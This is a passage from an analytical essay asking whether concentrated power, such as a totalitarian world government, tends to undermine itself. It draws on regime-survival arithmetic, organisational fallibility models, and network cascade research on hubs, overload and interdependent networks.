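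Gradual improvement can greatly raise a regime's chance of lasting. Suppose a new regime has a 2% chance of falling in each year of its first decade, 1% in each year of its second, and 0.5% in each year of its third, with the annual risk continuing to halve every ten years. Over all future time, the risks add up to 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + ..., or 0.4. The regime's chance of never falling is therefore about e^(−0.4), or 67%, even though it starts with the same annual risk as a historical monarchy. This result depends on the halving never stopping. If the annual risk got stuck at 1 in 10,000 because of a danger that nobody could remove, the regime would almost certainly fall within about 100,000 years.

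Estimates of the overall risk often combine the chance that someone gains total power with the chance that they keep it, but only the second bears on whether concentrated power undermines itself. In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. That could mean a 50% chance that it arises and a 10% chance that it then lasts, or the reverse. 80,000 Hours, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, considers the danger much less likely than Caplan does.

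Still, even if a totalitarian world government were certain to arise, Caplan's 5% chance of one lasting a thousand years would require a constant hazard of about 1 in 330 a year, far below the 1 in 50 for historical monarchies. Anyone who accepts his estimate must therefore believe either that a world government would be much safer for its rulers than earlier autocracies were, or that there is a modest chance of one with almost no risk of failing.

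## The view that the outcome depends on how the system is built

Most of the safeguards Finnveden and colleagues propose, such as spare copies at distant sites and staff with varied backgrounds, change how an institution is built without reducing its power. On the design view, details like these largely decide whether a controller survives, so we learn little about its chances from the concentration of power unless we also know how the parts of the system depend on one another.

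Suppose a company owns forty bakeries, each with its own oven and flour store. A fire in one leaves thirty-nine working. If the company instead bakes all its bread in one factory, a single fire empties all forty shops. The owner has the same power in both cases. Forty rival bakers could also be safe or fragile, depending on whether they all buy their flour from the same mill. So who decides and how the parts connect are separate variables.

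| | Parts that can fail separately | Parts that all rely on one thing |
|---|---|---|
| **One controller** | A corporation split into independent divisions that compete with each other | A dictatorship in which the army, party and courts all depend on one man |
| **Many controllers** | An economy in which many investors judge new ideas for themselves | Hundreds of companies whose products all run on the same AI model |

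The economist Raaj Sah gives the example of the divided corporation in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991). Kolt and colleagues worry about the shared AI model, and point out that a small defect in a model can spread to every application built on it. This can happen even if none of the companies using the model is powerful.

The two variables still affect each other. A supplier that hundreds of companies can't replace may raise its prices or dictate terms, which gives it control over them. A ruler may have good reason to keep his provinces dependent on him, even if that leaves them more vulnerable to accidents. A province with its own grain, power stations and soldiers can survive the loss of the capital, but it can also rebel more easily.

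### Accidents that no one planned for

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that two properties make some systems prone to disaster. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Suppose a dishwasher in a hospital canteen leaks through the floor onto the switch for the backup generator. No building plan would show that the two are linked. The other is tight coupling, meaning that a failure in one part quickly affects others. If the mains supply fails too, patients on ventilators have only minutes, so the staff have no time to work out what went wrong.

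According to Psych Safety's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, each failure in a normal accident may be trivial and have its own backup, and the accident results from the structure of the system. Perrow called these accidents normal because that structure makes them inevitable, even if they are rare. More safeguards may not help, because they add parts that can interact. Princeton University Press' *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown.

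Perrow thought tight coupling and complexity make opposite demands on central control. Tight coupling favours a strong centre, because people must carry out rehearsed orders at once. There is no time to argue, and one person's improvisation may endanger everyone else. In a complex system, the people nearest the trouble need to investigate and depart from their instructions, because the centre didn't foresee the problem. Central control suits a dam, which is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while the departments of a university can mostly run themselves because it is complex but loosely coupled. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that no way of distributing authority can meet both demands.

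If a whole society became like a nuclear plant, its controller could not make it safe just by taking more authority or giving some away, and would have to change the system itself. Perrow thought this was sometimes possible, and that better organisation and technology had made air traffic control simpler and looser. *Beyond Normal Accidents* calls his theory unnecessarily pessimistic about how well people can deal with complexity. Even if accidents are inevitable, as he argued, they would not necessarily remove whoever is in charge.

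In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow turned from individual plants to the whole United States. A review in American Scientist lists the three concentrations he blamed for the country's vulnerability: energy, including explosive and toxic substances; people, especially near such hazards; and economic and political power. He wanted to shrink these targets, a policy Stockton (2007) calls "target reduction". For example, an article in Communications of the ACM argues that New Orleans could be a third of its size, stand on higher ground behind fewer but safer levees, and still be one of the largest American ports.

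Perrow also wanted to disperse corporate power, since a few large companies run much of the country's infrastructure. But a company could disperse a hazard without being broken up, for example by storing its chlorine in fifty small tanks far apart. Breaking it up also might not disperse the hazard, since the smaller companies could store their chlorine side by side. The case for smaller companies therefore needs an argument beyond Perrow's case for smaller tanks, such as that large companies can more easily resist safety rules.

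### Separable parts and separate authorities

Herbert Simon gave a classic argument for separable parts in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if he puts it down to answer the telephone, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora first makes stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When Hora is interrupted, he therefore loses only the unit he is working on.

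If each step has a 1% chance of being interrupted, Tempus finishes an attempt with probability 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Hora finishes each unit with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. On average, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps to complete a watch, while Hora needs about 1,200.

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups but only weakly between them. He compared it to a well-insulated building whose rooms contain cubicles with thin partitions. If someone heats one cubicle, the warmth soon evens out across the room but takes much longer to reach the other rooms. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and over a longer period responds mainly to the average temperature of the others. A society built this way has time to deal with a local failure before it spreads to the rest of the country.

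Simon called such systems hierarchies, meaning that they consist of parts within parts. They don't need a ruler, so near decomposability fits either row of the table. A dictator could govern a country of nearly self-sufficient provinces if he could stop them from rebelling.

Polycentric governance also divides authority. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the term in 1961 for a system with many formally independent centres of decision-making. The centres may compete, make contracts or take their disputes to a shared court. Elinor Ostrom later compared American police departments serving similar neighbourhoods and found that large, centralised ones did not outperform smaller ones at direct services such as patrols. Larger organisations were better suited to some shared services, such as crime laboratories, so her findings support matching an authority's size to its task.

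A polycentric system differs from a well-designed dictatorship when the centre gives a bad order. A provincial manager has to obey, even if he is as well supplied as an independent governor. The governor can refuse, and if the policy fails elsewhere, people can compare the results. This is a strong reason to want independent authorities, but weaker evidence that a controller without them must fall.

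Parts designed as independent modules may also stop behaving independently. The physicist James Crutchfield (2020), in *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems*, argues that this happens as people build larger systems, find new uses for existing parts and connect them in new ways. The fragility these connections create is hard to see because no single designer planned them. He gives the example of portfolio insurance, which investment firms adopted to limit their own losses and which is implicated in the stock market crash of 19 October 1987.

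Crutchfield considers this process inevitable, but his examples don't establish that, because they come from systems that failed. He also admits that a highly structured system is fragile only under certain technical conditions. Still, he gives a good reason to doubt that a controller can rely on having built the system well. Someone would have to keep checking that its parts were still separate.

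### Two reviewers

Separating decisions has drawbacks as well as benefits. Sah and the economist Joseph Stiglitz analysed both in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), which compares organisations whose members all make honest mistakes. They call an organisation a hierarchy if two reviewers must both approve a project before it goes ahead, and a polyarchy if either reviewer can approve it alone.

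If two reviewers judge independently and each passes a project with probability p, the hierarchy passes it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). Suppose each reviewer passes a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3.

| | Good projects passed | Bad projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Hierarchy: both must agree | 64% | 9% |
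| Polyarchy: either is enough | 96% | 51% |

The hierarchy rejects more good projects, and the polyarchy accepts more bad ones. Which does better depends on how much good projects earn and bad ones lose. If there are 100 good projects that would each earn $1 million and 100 bad ones that would each lose $1 million, the hierarchy makes $55 million on average and the polyarchy $45 million. If a good project earns $2 million instead, the polyarchy makes $141 million and the hierarchy $119 million. The two make the same amount when a good project earns about $1.3 million. But if a good project earns $1 million and a bad one loses $10 million, the polyarchy loses $414 million and the hierarchy only $26 million.

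In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) thought the conditions that favour polyarchy were the more plausible. That may be true of ordinary investments, where investors can usually lose only what they put in. It is less plausible for decisions such as starting a nuclear war, where one needless approval could be fatal.

Hierarchy in their sense is also not the same as dictatorship. It includes a president who needs the consent of parliament and the courts, even though the constitution spreads power widely, whereas a dictator who consults nobody is a single reviewer. Sah and Stiglitz say they did not examine the supposed link between hierarchy and authoritarian rule.

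Mixed designs can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose two separate departments each contain two reviewers who must agree, and either department can approve a project. A project then passes with probability 1 − (1 − p²)², which is 87% for good projects and 17% for bad ones. Replacing each reviewer with a copy of the whole four-person arrangement changes these figures to 94% and 6%. Repeating this step can make the error rate arbitrarily small, but each repetition quadruples the number of reviewers. The result also requires the reviewers to judge independently, as does voting among copies of an AI system.

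Sah and Stiglitz reject one defence of concentrated control, that a central ruler can set up any of these arrangements, including a polyarchy, and so should do at least as well as a decentralised society. They argue that a superior with the right to intervene will be expected to use it when something goes wrong, and must gather information to know when. A hierarchy becomes equivalent to a polyarchy only if the superior firmly commits not to intervene. A ruler with no court or rival above him may find it very hard to make such a commitment believable, since he can always break it.

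### Better and worse under one ruler

Sah later applied the same reasoning to whole societies. A country's wealth is like money divided equally among investment managers whose abilities nobody can reliably judge in advance. If each manager's return has variance σ² and they act independently, the average return of n managers has variance σ²/n. A country with one manager has the same expected return as a country with 25, but five times the standard deviation. A country ruled by one person may get Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore through decades of rapid growth, or Idi Amin, who ruined Uganda.

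A very bad ruler may also do damage that outlasts him. Sah argues that if a country's wealth or credit falls below some threshold, its performance may suffer for many years. In that case, greater variation in performance also lowers the average. Centralised appointments have a similar effect. If one manager chooses both her own successor and her colleague's, both successors will probably be as good or bad as she is.

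Centralised societies could try to choose their few rulers more carefully, as the Chinese imperial examinations were meant to do. Sah doubts that this solves the problem, because candidates learn how to pass the test and the test changes more slowly than the abilities a society needs. Having many decision-makers with different strengths reduces the harm from selecting for the wrong abilities.

Data on economic growth support his main prediction. Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, found that growth rates varied more in centralised societies, both between countries and within countries over time. The best and the worst performers were both more likely to be autocracies. According to *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, the variance in their data was 4.5 times higher in dictatorships, so the standard deviation was about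 twice as large.

That difference matters most in the worst years. Suppose yearly growth follows a bell curve around 2%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points in a democracy. The economy would then shrink by more than 7% in about one year in 740. With 4.5 times the variance, it would shrink that much in about one year in 13. Real growth doesn't follow a bell curve exactly, but the example shows how a moderate increase in variation can make disasters far more common. If disasters bring down rulers, this would support the self-undermining view.

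It is less clear whether the rulers themselves cause the variation. Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, found that growth varied far more within leaders' terms than between leaders, especially in autocracies. This counts against Sah's explanation, because a dictator's ability presumably doesn't change much from year to year. Easterly also considers that democracies may be better at dampening shocks from outside the political system. If so, autocracies would be fragile because of how they respond to shocks, rather than because they depend on one person's ability.

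The structure of an autocracy also seems to matter. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compared economic growth in 176 countries from 1961 to 2010. Growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in autocracies with strong parties or other institutions, and 1.37% in personalist autocracies. It varied more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies, but only personalist regimes had a markedly lower average. Their lower growth also appeared in most of the comparisons that adjusted for each country's earlier income. Over fifty years, growing one percentage point faster each year makes a country about 64% richer than it would otherwise be.

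These results favour the design view, since regimes that all deny their people a free vote can perform very differently. But institutionalised autocracies also disperse some power within the elite, so the comparison can't cleanly separate the effect of design from the effect of concentration. It also measures economic growth rather than whether a regime survives, and a ruler can stay in power for decades despite a poor economy.

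### How power becomes shared or concentrated

In the systems discussed so far, the distribution of power has been fixed. Freddie Papazyan, an economist at Texas Tech University, let it change in a model that he presented at the American Economic Association's 2025 meeting. In *Power Consolidation in Groups* (2024), N families compete in every generation for a prize of fixed size. Each family inherits a stock of power, which decays over time, and can spend resources to build more, up to a maximum. Building power quickly takes disproportionately more resources than building it slowly.

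If family i has power xᵢ, it wins the prize with probability Hᵢ = e^(λxᵢ) / Σ e^(λxⱼ), where the sum covers all the families. λ measures how decisive power is. At λ = 0, the winner is random, and at a very high λ the strongest family almost always wins. A family's chance of winning rises with its power at the rate λHᵢ(1 − Hᵢ), which is greatest when Hᵢ is one half. A family therefore has most reason to invest when it is evenly matched with all its rivals combined, and it gives up when it has fallen far behind.

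Three kinds of distribution can be stable, in the sense that power returns to them after a small disturbance:

- Power is shared equally. Every family holds the maximum, and this is stable if the benefit of the last unit of power exceeds the cost of maintaining it. Every family can also hold none, if the first unit would bring no more than it costs.
- A few oligarchs hold the maximum and everyone else holds nothing. This is stable if each oligarch still gains from maintaining its power against the others, while a powerless family would gain no more from a first unit than it costs.
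- One dictator holds power. The powerless families again have no reason to start building. The dictator either gains from maintaining the maximum or settles at a lower level, where it would rebuild after a small loss and let a small excess decay.

Several of these stable distributions are possible in the same society, and its starting point determines which one it reaches. When three families start out nearly equal, competition keeps them equal. If one starts far ahead, the others become discouraged and the leader becomes a dictator.

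Papazyan's main result is that equal sharing of the maximum breaks down in large groups. With N equal families, each wins with probability 1/N, so sharing is stable only if λ(N − 1)/N² exceeds the marginal cost of maintaining power. Suppose λ is 4 and that cost is 0.3. The expression equals 0.64 with five families and about 0.31 with twelve, so sharing is stable. With thirteen it falls to about 0.28, and sharing collapses. Dictatorships and small oligarchies can remain stable in groups of any size if the maximum is high enough. Thousands of powerless families each have a tiny chance of winning, but together they give the dictator a reason to keep building power.

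The result depends on how far ahead people look. Papazyan's players live for one generation and care only about that generation. If they were extremely patient, the only stable outcome would be for every family to hold the maximum power, because building it would require a limited sacrifice and the benefits would last for ever.

Historical evidence also suggests that a larger population needn't lead to dictatorship. Independent Media Institute's *Scale Raises the Ceiling* (2026) reports a study of 31 premodern societies in which population size alone did not explain how far elites concentrated power, while how governments raised revenue mattered a great deal. This doesn't refute the model, because its N can stand for competing groups rather than people.

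The model keeps the prize the same size whoever wins, which is the more important limitation for the question of collapse, because a dictator in it cannot exhaust the farms, cause a blackout or bring down the economy. Papazyan shows that competition alone need not remove a dictator, but leaves open whether a dictator would ruin the society that produces the prize. He also points out that a large enough shock can move a society from one stable distribution to another.

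### Where the three views part

The three views lead to different answers to these questions:

1. Does a dominant centre make failures spread further? If it does so however the rest of the network is arranged, the design view is in trouble.
2. When a hub fails, does its owner lose power? Defenders of durability expect the owner to pass much of the cost to customers or subjects.
3. Can a controller learn enough to notice and correct mistakes? The self-undermining view says that fear and distance will keep bad news from the top. On the design view, independent sources of information might prevent this.
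4. Will the people who enforce a ruler's orders keep obeying, and could machines replace them if they don't?
5. Will the controller use up something irreplaceable, perhaps without knowing how little is left?
6. Can a controller afford a resilient design? Parts that work without the centre limit the damage from accidents, but they may also help rebels, and a promise to leave them alone may not be credible.
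7. When a controller falls, does another soon take its place?
8. Would advanced AI remove the old causes of failure, or would it replace them with a flaw shared by every machine on which the ruler depends?

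## Whether networks with a dominant centre suffer larger cascades

Researchers often study cascades by modelling a system as a network, in which nodes represent things such as banks or power stations and links represent the connections between them. A node's degree is its number of links, and a hub is a node with a very high degree. In most of these models, hubs protect a network against some failures and make others much worse.

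### Random losses and targeted attacks

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. They built an even network by linking pairs of nodes at random, so most nodes had a similar number of links. They built a hub network by adding one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. A node with 100 links was ten times as likely to gain the next one as a node with ten. Networks that grow this way, which physicists call scale-free, have a few very large hubs and many nodes with few links.

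Albert and colleagues then removed nodes and measured the average number of steps between those that remained. When they removed 5% of the nodes at random, distances in the hub network didn't change, because almost all the removed nodes had few links. When they removed the 5% with the most links, distances doubled. In the even network, it made little difference which nodes they removed. They also measured how many nodes they had to remove before a network broke into small fragments, and repeated the tests on maps of the internet and part of the web.

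| Network | Nodes removed at random | Best-connected nodes removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Even network | Breaks up at about 28% | Breaks up at about 28% |
| Hub network | Shrinks slowly, with no sudden break | Breaks up at about 18% |
| Internet | Holds together at high rates of loss | Breaks up at about 3% |
| Part of the web | Holds together at high rates of loss | Breaks up at about 6.7% |

Food webs seem to behave similarly. According to *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, theory predicts that they would hold together until about 95% of species had been lost at random, but in simulations they fell apart once the best-connected 20% were removed.

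The right-hand column matters more for a ruler with powerful enemies, because enemies choose their targets. A ruler without rivals mostly faces accidents, which usually hit something minor. The finding therefore supports both sides of the argument, since it shows how a centralised society could be easy to bring down and why one without enemies might survive many accidents.

Albert and colleagues measured only whether nodes were still connected, which is a rough guide to whether a system still works. A phone network may connect every customer and still be too congested to use. Even connection can be hard to judge. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, cite another study of the web, which found that the web can stay well connected even when every page with five or more links is removed.

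### Cascades of behaviour

In the experiments by Albert and colleagues, a failed node doesn't make its neighbours fail. Watts added a rule for how change spreads in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002). Every node starts "off" and has a threshold φ. It turns "on" once at least that fraction of its neighbours are on, and then stays on. Turning on could mean joining a bank run, buying a fax machine or shutting down.

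Suppose every node turns on when the fraction of its neighbours that are on reaches a threshold φ of 0.18. A node with five neighbours turns on as soon as one of them does, because one fifth is more than 0.18, but a node with six neighbours needs two. Watts calls a node vulnerable if a single neighbour can turn it on, which requires its number of neighbours, k, to be at most 1/φ. A small disturbance can sweep through a very large network only if enough vulnerable nodes are linked to one another.

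Watts worked out how many are enough. Let p_k be the share of nodes with degree k, ρ_k the share of those nodes that are vulnerable, and z the average degree. A random link leads to a node of degree k with probability kp_k/z, and that node has k − 1 other links along which to pass the disturbance on. Large cascades are therefore possible if

Σ ρ_k k(k − 1)p_k / z > 1,

which means that each link carrying the disturbance leads, on average, to more than one further link that carries it.

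With a threshold of 0.18 and links placed at random, large cascades happen only when nodes have an average of about one to six neighbours. A disturbance has too few paths to spread far if there are fewer links, and if there are more, most nodes have so many neighbours that a change in just one doesn't alter their behaviour. Adding links can therefore make a sparse network more dangerous and a dense one safer.

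Near the upper limit, large cascades are rare but enormous. In one set of 1,000 trials, with an average of 6.14 neighbours, Watts saw only one large cascade, and it took over the whole network. Judged by the other 999 trials, the network would have seemed very stable. This is a reason to doubt that decades of calm prove a government's system is sound.

Unequal degrees made random disturbances less likely to spread in this model, because a hub with 200 neighbours is hard to turn on and the nodes that turn on easily have few links. But near the edges of the range in which cascades occur, the chance that a node starts one once it has turned on is roughly proportional to its degree, so a hub with 200 links would be about 50 times as likely to start one as a node with four. Unequal thresholds, by contrast, made large cascades more likely, because a node that turns on easily may also have many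 links. This matters for revolts because some people need much less encouragement to join than others.

The rule gives every neighbour equal weight, which fits the spread of rumours better than the loss of supplies. A hospital may have fifty suppliers, but it will close if the one that provides its electricity fails. Watts's finding that hubs make a network more stable is therefore weak evidence about networks whose centre provides something essential.

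### Overload

A hub's failure can also spread because other parts of the network have to take over its work. Suppose 100,000 cars cross a river every day on ten bridges, each able to carry 20% more than its usual traffic. If every bridge carries 10,000 cars and one closes, the other nine must carry about 11,100 each, which is within their limit of 12,000. Now suppose one large bridge carries 55,000 cars and the other nine carry 5,000 each. If the large bridge closes, the small ones must also carry about 11,100 each, but their limit is 6,000, so they all jam.

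Motter and Lai modelled cascades in networks of about 5,000 nodes. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route, and a node's initial load L is the number of these routes that pass through it. Each node can handle a load of (1 + a)L, where aL is its spare capacity. When a node fails, traffic takes new routes, any overloaded nodes fail too, and the process repeats until no remaining node is overloaded.

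With 20% spare capacity, the loss of a single node with a very high load disabled or cut off more than 60% of a hub network. With 100% spare capacity, it still disabled or cut off more than 20%. A random failure usually did almost nothing. For example, one particular node out of 5,000 might bring down 3,000 others if it failed. A random failure hits that node only once in 5,000 times, so that node adds only 0.6 to the average number of nodes lost. An enemy who can find and attack it brings down all 3,000, which is 5,000 times as many.

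In Motter and Lai's model, a network in which every node had three links suffered no cascade after an accident or an attack, even with only 5% spare capacity. A hub network with about the same number of links shrank to less than a tenth of its size. This is strong evidence that, within the model, uneven loads cause the large cascades. More links would also have helped, but Motter and Lai point out that links cost money.

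A network can be more vulnerable to losing a heavily loaded node than to losing its best-connected one. In the power grid of the western United States, stations have fairly similar numbers of links but very unequal loads. Removing the best-connected stations caused no large cascade, but losing a single heavily loaded one left less than half the grid connected, even when each station could carry twice its normal load. Similarly, the office that everyone in an organisation reports to may not be the one whose loss would stop the work.

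These figures aren't forecasts for real grids, where electricity divides among all the available routes instead of following the shortest one, and engineers can give important lines extra capacity. In the model, each node's spare capacity depends only on its ordinary load, so a minor node gets no extra capacity even if it may have to take over from a major one.

### Two networks that depend on each other

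A power station needs computers to control it, and the computers need electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled two networks with the same number of nodes, in which each node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if it still belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network and its partner works.

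Suppose some power stations fail. The computers that depend on them fail too, which cuts other computers off from the main cluster. Those computers stop working, so their power stations fail, and so on. If links within both networks are random and the average degree is k, the equations that Buldyrev and colleagues derive reduce to

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²,

where p is the share of nodes that survive the initial failure and P is the share still working at the end. The term e^(−kP) is the chance that a node has no link to the working cluster in one network. The bracket is squared because the node needs such a link in both. For a single network, the same equation holds without the square.

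With an average degree of four, the results are as follows.

| Initial loss | Single network still connected | Two dependent networks still working |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

The single network would shrink gradually to nothing as the initial loss rose to 75%. The dependent networks still work fairly well after losing 38% of their nodes, but losing one more percentage point makes them collapse completely. When P is small, the right-hand side of the equation shrinks as P², faster than P itself, so a small working cluster can't sustain itself. Even with no initial loss, two dependent networks need an average degree of about 2.46 to work at all, compared with 1 for a single network. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) treats this contrast between gradual and abrupt failure as a general feature of interdependent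 systems.

Hubs hold a single network together after random losses, but they lose this advantage when networks depend on each other. A hub's partner in the other network may have only one or two links, and if the partner loses them, the hub fails too. For a given number of links, a network with more hubs also has more nodes with very few links, which are easy to cut off. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, among networks with an average degree of four, those with more unequal degrees collapsed after smaller random losses. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Systems* (2017) cites work suggesting that hubs also make dependent networks hard to protect against targeted attacks.

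Accidents alone can bring down a centralised system if its hubs depend on minor parts of another system, so the earlier result is less reassuring for a ruler without enemies. A dictator may guard his palace and main power stations, for example, but overlook the small firm that maintains the software for both.

The model by Buldyrev and colleagues assumes that no node can function without its partner and that partners are matched at random. Engineers who know a system is important can give it a backup generator or manual controls, or connect it to a more reliable partner. The model shows how dangerous dependence can be without such precautions.

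### Dominant suppliers and shared losses

*The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) showed that trouble in a single industry can noticeably affect a large economy if some industries are far more important than others as suppliers. Economists had long argued that such trouble hardly affects the whole economy, because one industry's bad year coincides with another's good one.

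Suppose an economy has 100 sectors whose output varies independently, each with a standard deviation of 10%. If sector i has weight wᵢ in the total, and the weights sum to one, the standard deviation of the total is 10% × √(Σwᵢ²). With equal weights, this is 10% × √(100 × 0.01²), or 1%. If one sector has half the weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, it is 10% × √(0.5² + 99 × 0.00505²), or about 5%.

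Splitting the unequal economy into more sectors doesn't remove the volatility that comes from its dominant sector. With 10,000 sectors, the equal economy would vary by only 0.1%, but the unequal one would still vary by 5%. In the extreme case that Acemoglu and colleagues consider, one sector supplies all the others, and its weight is about one minus labour's share of production costs. If labour accounts for half of costs, the supplier's weight is about half, as in the example.

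This result comes closer than the earlier ones to a general law against dominant centres, because the total must vary by at least half as much as the dominant sector does, however the other sectors are arranged. But a controller could cancel the disadvantage by making the centre steadier. In the example with 100 sectors, the total would vary by only 1% if the dominant sector varied by about 1.7% instead of 10%, making it nearly six times as steady as an ordinary sector. That may be possible for a power company but harder for a personal dictatorship.

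Whether shocks average out depends on how unequally sectors rely on one another, rather than on the number of connections. If every sector relies equally on every other, shocks average out as well as they do when no sector relies on any other. Indirect connections matter too. In 2008 the chief executive of Ford asked the US Senate to support his rivals General Motors and Chrysler. All three companies bought from many of the same suppliers, and he feared that if either rival collapsed, Ford's factories would be in trouble within days.

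Using American data on 474 industries, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that volatility falls more slowly than 1/n^0.15 as the number of sectors n grows, whereas with independent shocks to equally weighted sectors it would fall as 1/n^0.5. Going from 100 sectors to 10,000 would therefore at most halve volatility instead of dividing it by ten. The United States has no single dominant supplier, so a market economy can be lopsided without anyone planning it. The model also describes ordinary ups and downs, such as a 5% swing, rather than collapse.

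Banks complicate this further because they can share losses. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2013) describes one view that a bank with many partners is safer because it depends little on any one of them, and an opposing view that close connections let trouble spread like an epidemic. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi concluded in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015) that either view can be right, depending on the size of the shock.

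As a simplified example, suppose each of ten banks can absorb a loss of $10 million. If they share losses equally, an $80 million loss at one bank costs each of them $8 million, and all survive. But a $120 million loss costs each of them $12 million, and all ten fail. If the banks were unconnected, either loss would ruin only the bank where it occurred.

Such a network has no dominant bank, so this isn't direct evidence about hubs. But a strong central government often shares losses in a similar way, by taxing every province to help one that floods. It might therefore cope better than separate provinces with most disasters, but be in greater danger from a few very large ones.

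### A centre that stops the cascade

In all these models, nobody intervenes once the failures begin. Real systems often have a central authority whose job is to intervene, and a defender of concentrated control can argue that a strong centre prevents more cascades than it causes.

Central banks act as lenders of last resort, lending to banks that can't borrow elsewhere. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $90 million and has $10 million in cash and $95 million in sound long-term loans. Frightened depositors ask for $30 million. To raise the missing $20 million quickly, the bank might have to sell $40 million of loans at half price, and that loss would make it insolvent. Its failure could then frighten the depositors of other banks. If the central bank lends it $20 million against the same loans, the bank survives and depositors at other banks have less reason to withdraw their money.

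Authorities sometimes extend such help beyond ordinary banks. Crutchfield recalls the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which had built up a portfolio of about $100 billion on $5 billion of assets. In 1998 the Federal Reserve and other financial firms rescued it because they feared its bankruptcy would harm everyone else. When a centre stops a cascade by rescuing a firm, it may also encourage other firms to take similar risks and so make the next cascade larger.

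Grid operators can stop a blackout from spreading by cutting off some customers, or by splitting the grid into islands that each balance their own supply and demand. Motter (2004), in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, tested a similar idea in his overload model. He removed the most heavily loaded 0.1% of nodes from a hub network with 50% spare capacity. Without a defence, about 6% of the network stayed connected. When he then quickly switched off a well-chosen share of the least important nodes, about 60% stayed connected.

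This works because minor nodes generate more traffic than they carry for others, so switching them off relieves the remaining hubs while hardly breaking up the network. Switching off too few lets the cascade continue, while switching off too many does more damage than the cascade would have done. Motter's defence also depends on timing, since it takes place after the first failures but before the overloads spread. Kolt and colleagues make a similar argument about regulating AI. Acting early on poor information may prevent a harm that can't be prevented by the time good information is available, just as a lockdown works best before an epidemic has spread.

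Motter's result is good evidence that intervention can contain a cascade, but weaker evidence that this requires a powerful centre. Switching off the nodes with the fewest links worked almost as well as choosing nodes by load or position, and each node could count its own links. Someone would still have to recognise the emergency and decide how many nodes to cut, but much of the rest could be done locally under a simple rule agreed in advance.

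The defence also protects the centre by letting the edge fail, as when customers in a remote valley lose their electricity so that the capital can keep its own. That may be the right decision, since otherwise almost everyone would lose power, but it also lets a controller shift harm onto others, which makes the controller's own fall less likely. However, Crutchfield points out that measures meant to contain local faults in power grids have themselves led to major blackouts.

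Monkeys provide some experimental evidence. In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006) temporarily removed a few powerful males from a large captive group of pigtailed macaques. These males had policed the group by stepping into other monkeys' fights. Without them, the group became less stable. Porter (2006), in *monkey police*, quotes the study's findings that the remaining monkeys had fewer partners on average, could reach fewer others indirectly, formed tighter cliques and mixed more with monkeys similar to themselves.

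Scientific American's *Monkey Police Provide Social Stability* reports that removing a low-ranking monkey had no such effect, so the disturbance of taking an animal away probably did not cause the change. No other monkey took over the policing. But the researchers kept the removals short, partly because longer ones might have started fights over dominance. They also left the dominant female in the group, although she sometimes policed too. The experiment therefore shows what happens soon after a group loses its police. Over several months, the group might have found new police or learned to manage without them.

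The finding can support either side. The powerful males kept the group together, as defenders of central control would expect, but the group's stability depended on a few individuals whom nobody immediately replaced. The finding also doesn't show that central policing is common, and Flack (2005) calls centralised conflict management rare in animal societies. In a separate paper, Flack (2005) explores whether easy and effective policing depends on the group agreeing that certain individuals can use force successfully. If so, a ruler whom many people think they could defeat might be a much less useful peacemaker.

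### From hubs to rulers

Evidence about network hubs applies to a ruler only as far as his power depends on a hub, such as a single payment system or a capital through which all the railways run. Many others depend on a hub, but that does not necessarily let the people who run it get what they want over others' resistance, as a ruler can. The staff of a substation that supplies half a country may have no political influence at all. Conversely, a king may rule provinces that could feed and defend themselves without him. The hubs that Albert and colleagues modelled grew only because new nodes tended to link to well-connected ones.

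Even then, the models cover only part of the self-undermining view. The controller's added risk depends on how often serious failures happen and how likely each one is to remove him from power. Most of the models start by removing a node and then measure how far the damage spreads, so they can't show how often nodes fail in practice. The overload model also can't show whether a blackout covering 60% of a country would lead to a revolution or only to a week of complaints.

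These models also leave out repair. Nodes that fail in the models of Motter and Lai or Buldyrev and colleagues never recover, and nodes that turn on in Watts's model stay on. That is reasonable for the first hours of a crisis. But a failure is a collapse only if it lasts, which depends on how people respond. Engineers restart power stations, and governments can appoint new ministers within a day.

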